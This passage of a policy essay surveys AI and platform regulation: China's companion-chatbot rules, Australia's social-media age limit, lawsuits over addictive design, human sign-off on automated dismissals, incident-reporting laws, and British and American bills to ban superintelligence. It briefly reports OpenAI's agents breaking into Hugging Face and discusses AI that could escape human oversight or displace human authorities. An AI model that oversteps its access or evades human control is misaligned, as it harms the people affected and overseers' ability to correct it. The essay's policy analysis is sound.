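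Under Oberman's model, a reminder changes very little, because it repeats something the user knows and the adviser still gains approval by building reliance. An earlier draft of California's law came closer to addressing that incentive. It would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which also keeps people playing slot machines. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill.

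China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred companies from designing services to create emotional dependence, control users' psychology or replace social contact. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable their customisable human-like agents as the date approached. That suggests the rules are a real burden on companies. It also shows a drawback, which is that some people who were using a companion harmlessly lose it.

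Australia took a blunter approach to social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to keep under-16s from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January, they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Because the limit applies to everyone under 16, it helps with the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. But it doesn't change the feed that adults already see and that children can see once they turn 16.

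American courts have considered addictive design under ordinary injury law. A 1996 federal law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over how the companies had built their products. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said their design had damaged her mental health as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI settled without a ruling on whether a chatbot's maker is liable for what the chatbot tells a child.

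Meta takes in $6 million in less than 20 minutes, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and their combined cost could make changing the design cheaper than keeping it. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, and much of the evidence about young users became public this way. But a lawsuit has to begin with an injury, and someone whose tastes or habits of thought have slowly changed has none to show a jury.

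### Does a human signature preserve influence?

In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. European data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to similarly serious decisions made by software alone. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring.

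A requirement like this is easy to satisfy on paper. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed rejections of more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Reviews of dismissals could be similarly brief. If software picks out 200 workers and a manager has an hour to review the list, she has 18 seconds for each worker.

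The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to the software or overrule it in the wrong cases. He added that such policies can make a bad system look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the nearest human may also take the blame for a machine she barely controlled.

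Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person formally makes it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank employee made the final decision on each loan, but the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a manager who always follows the software's list is not making the decision. A regulator could apply the same test by checking how often reviewers reject the software's choice, how long they take and whether anyone penalises them for disagreeing.

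Even a careful review would protect only some of what Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. It gives a dismissed nurse someone who must explain the decision and whom she can challenge, but it doesn't make the hospital need nurses. The hospital can obey the rule and still not replace nurses who retire, and if a ward needs only one manager to sign forms, its staff have no power to strike. The Hollywood writers' deal protects more because it covers the writing itself.

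### Reports, audits and bans

Incident reports let governments recognise dangers sooner. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours in ordinary cases. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which matter because companies report only what they have noticed and chosen to describe.

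If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, almost four weeks before it told Australia. The state laws might not have covered the breach, because they are mainly about catastrophes. None of these laws would require anyone to report that a hospital could no longer run its wards without computers.

Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a law, described in Common Dreams, that would require AI developers to post information about their training runs in a public database that academics, auditors and rivals could watch in real time. This would reduce the dependence on a company's own judgement, but it would also show competitors and foreign governments what each developer is doing.

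Two bills would ban the most dangerous AI systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one of them in Britain in September, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to displace, circumvent or neutralise human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build it. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, and this one went towards its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, without government support.

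Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, which some might say already describes models on sale. The later version, reported in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people in most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

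The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Democrats will control the next one, but they would have to reintroduce the bill and overcome a presidential veto.

Either law would target a sudden takeover rather than the gradual spread of ordinary systems through offices and hospitals. Sobel's wording about displacing human authorities comes close to covering this gradual spread, but only where it seriously damages national security.

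### Britain's warning of 30 November

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, did not at first advocate AI regulation. On 7 September his AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents with AI agents. He announced money for defence and research but no law on the most advanced models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The next day the government declined to support Sobel's bill, though it was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to reconsider, and the government again refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

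Parliament's committees then asked for stronger measures than the government had offered, though not a ban. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single regulator and better ways to challenge automated decisions. In November the business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a regulator that can pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but currently has no legal power to demand access to them.

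On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He read from a letter in which the institute had written that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though this remained "highly uncertain" (quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). Burnham wants countries to agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers must disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts must be able to check them, and that AI must serve the public and be kept from criminals. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee and seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of the largest economies in 2027.

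The bill Burnham promised to pass concerns cyber security, and for now he is asking AI companies to cooperate rather than compelling them. His summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. If the UN panel's estimate held until then, the complexity of the tasks AI can do would grow between three and eight times in that year. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he conceded the world needed to move faster. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who complained that it took a cyberattack on the welfare ministry to get his attention. That is a small example of premise 4, but he changed his mind within five months, so it doesn't prove that governments can't learn.

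### The Trump administration's case

President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration regards the lead over China as a matter of national security, because whichever country has the best AI may also have the best weapons and cyber defences. It also argues that fifty different state laws would burden small companies most. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and asked for a federal law that would override them but leave states free to protect children. His officials also attack the DSA as foreign censorship of American platforms.

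In June Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue. The accord of 29 September commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Voluntary arrangements like these have the advantage of speed, since a president can make them in weeks, whereas the AI Act took years.

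The most obvious objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it. A company could leave as soon as compliance became expensive, which is when the public would need the accord most. Even a strong president can't respond to an incident that nobody has reported, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The American body that tests advanced models has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

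Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against some measures than others. If the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, China might overtake it. Sanders and Casar would respond with treaties and export controls, but a treaty requires each side to detect cheating, and a training run is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion. Rivalry is a weak argument against rules for feeds, companion chatbots or dismissals, because endless scrolling by American teenagers does not help national defence and China has regulated human-like chatbots more strictly than the US federal government has.

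### What regulation can cost

Rules can take away benefits that people would have chosen. Britain's business committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure doesn't measure the cost of regulation, because the committee also thinks good safeguards would encourage firms to adopt AI, but a badly designed rule could delay some of the gain. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The ban caused little lasting loss, largely because people turned to tools for getting round it.

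Regulators can also come to serve the industry they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, because they understood the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators will be tempted to do the same, since most of the experts work for the companies. The White House accord seems to let developers choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient. A public regulator with its own technical staff would be less exposed to capture, which is an argument for spending more on regulation rather than for having none.

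Weak enforcement is a simpler problem. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in under half an hour. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act's bans, and many missed the deadline. An unenforced law may be worse than no law if it leads people to think that companies are being monitored.

The hardest objection for supporters of premise 5 is that governments also want to steer people. China's 2022 rules on recommender systems give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, a right most Americans don't have. They also require platforms to promote mainstream values and spread "positive energy", which in practice means what the Communist Party approves of. Democratic governments are tempted too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his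 administration's standard of ideological neutrality, which gives companies that want government contracts a reason to adjust their models' answers. The AI Act's bans don't apply to systems used only for national security.

This objection is strongest against laws that let officials judge content or decide which opinions are manipulated. It is much weaker against laws that make companies publish what their feeds maximise, give researchers access to data or let dismissed workers demand a real hearing, because citizens could use those powers against governments as well as companies. A right to choose one's own feed is harder for a government to abuse than a power to choose everyone's feed, but it does little for people who never open the settings.
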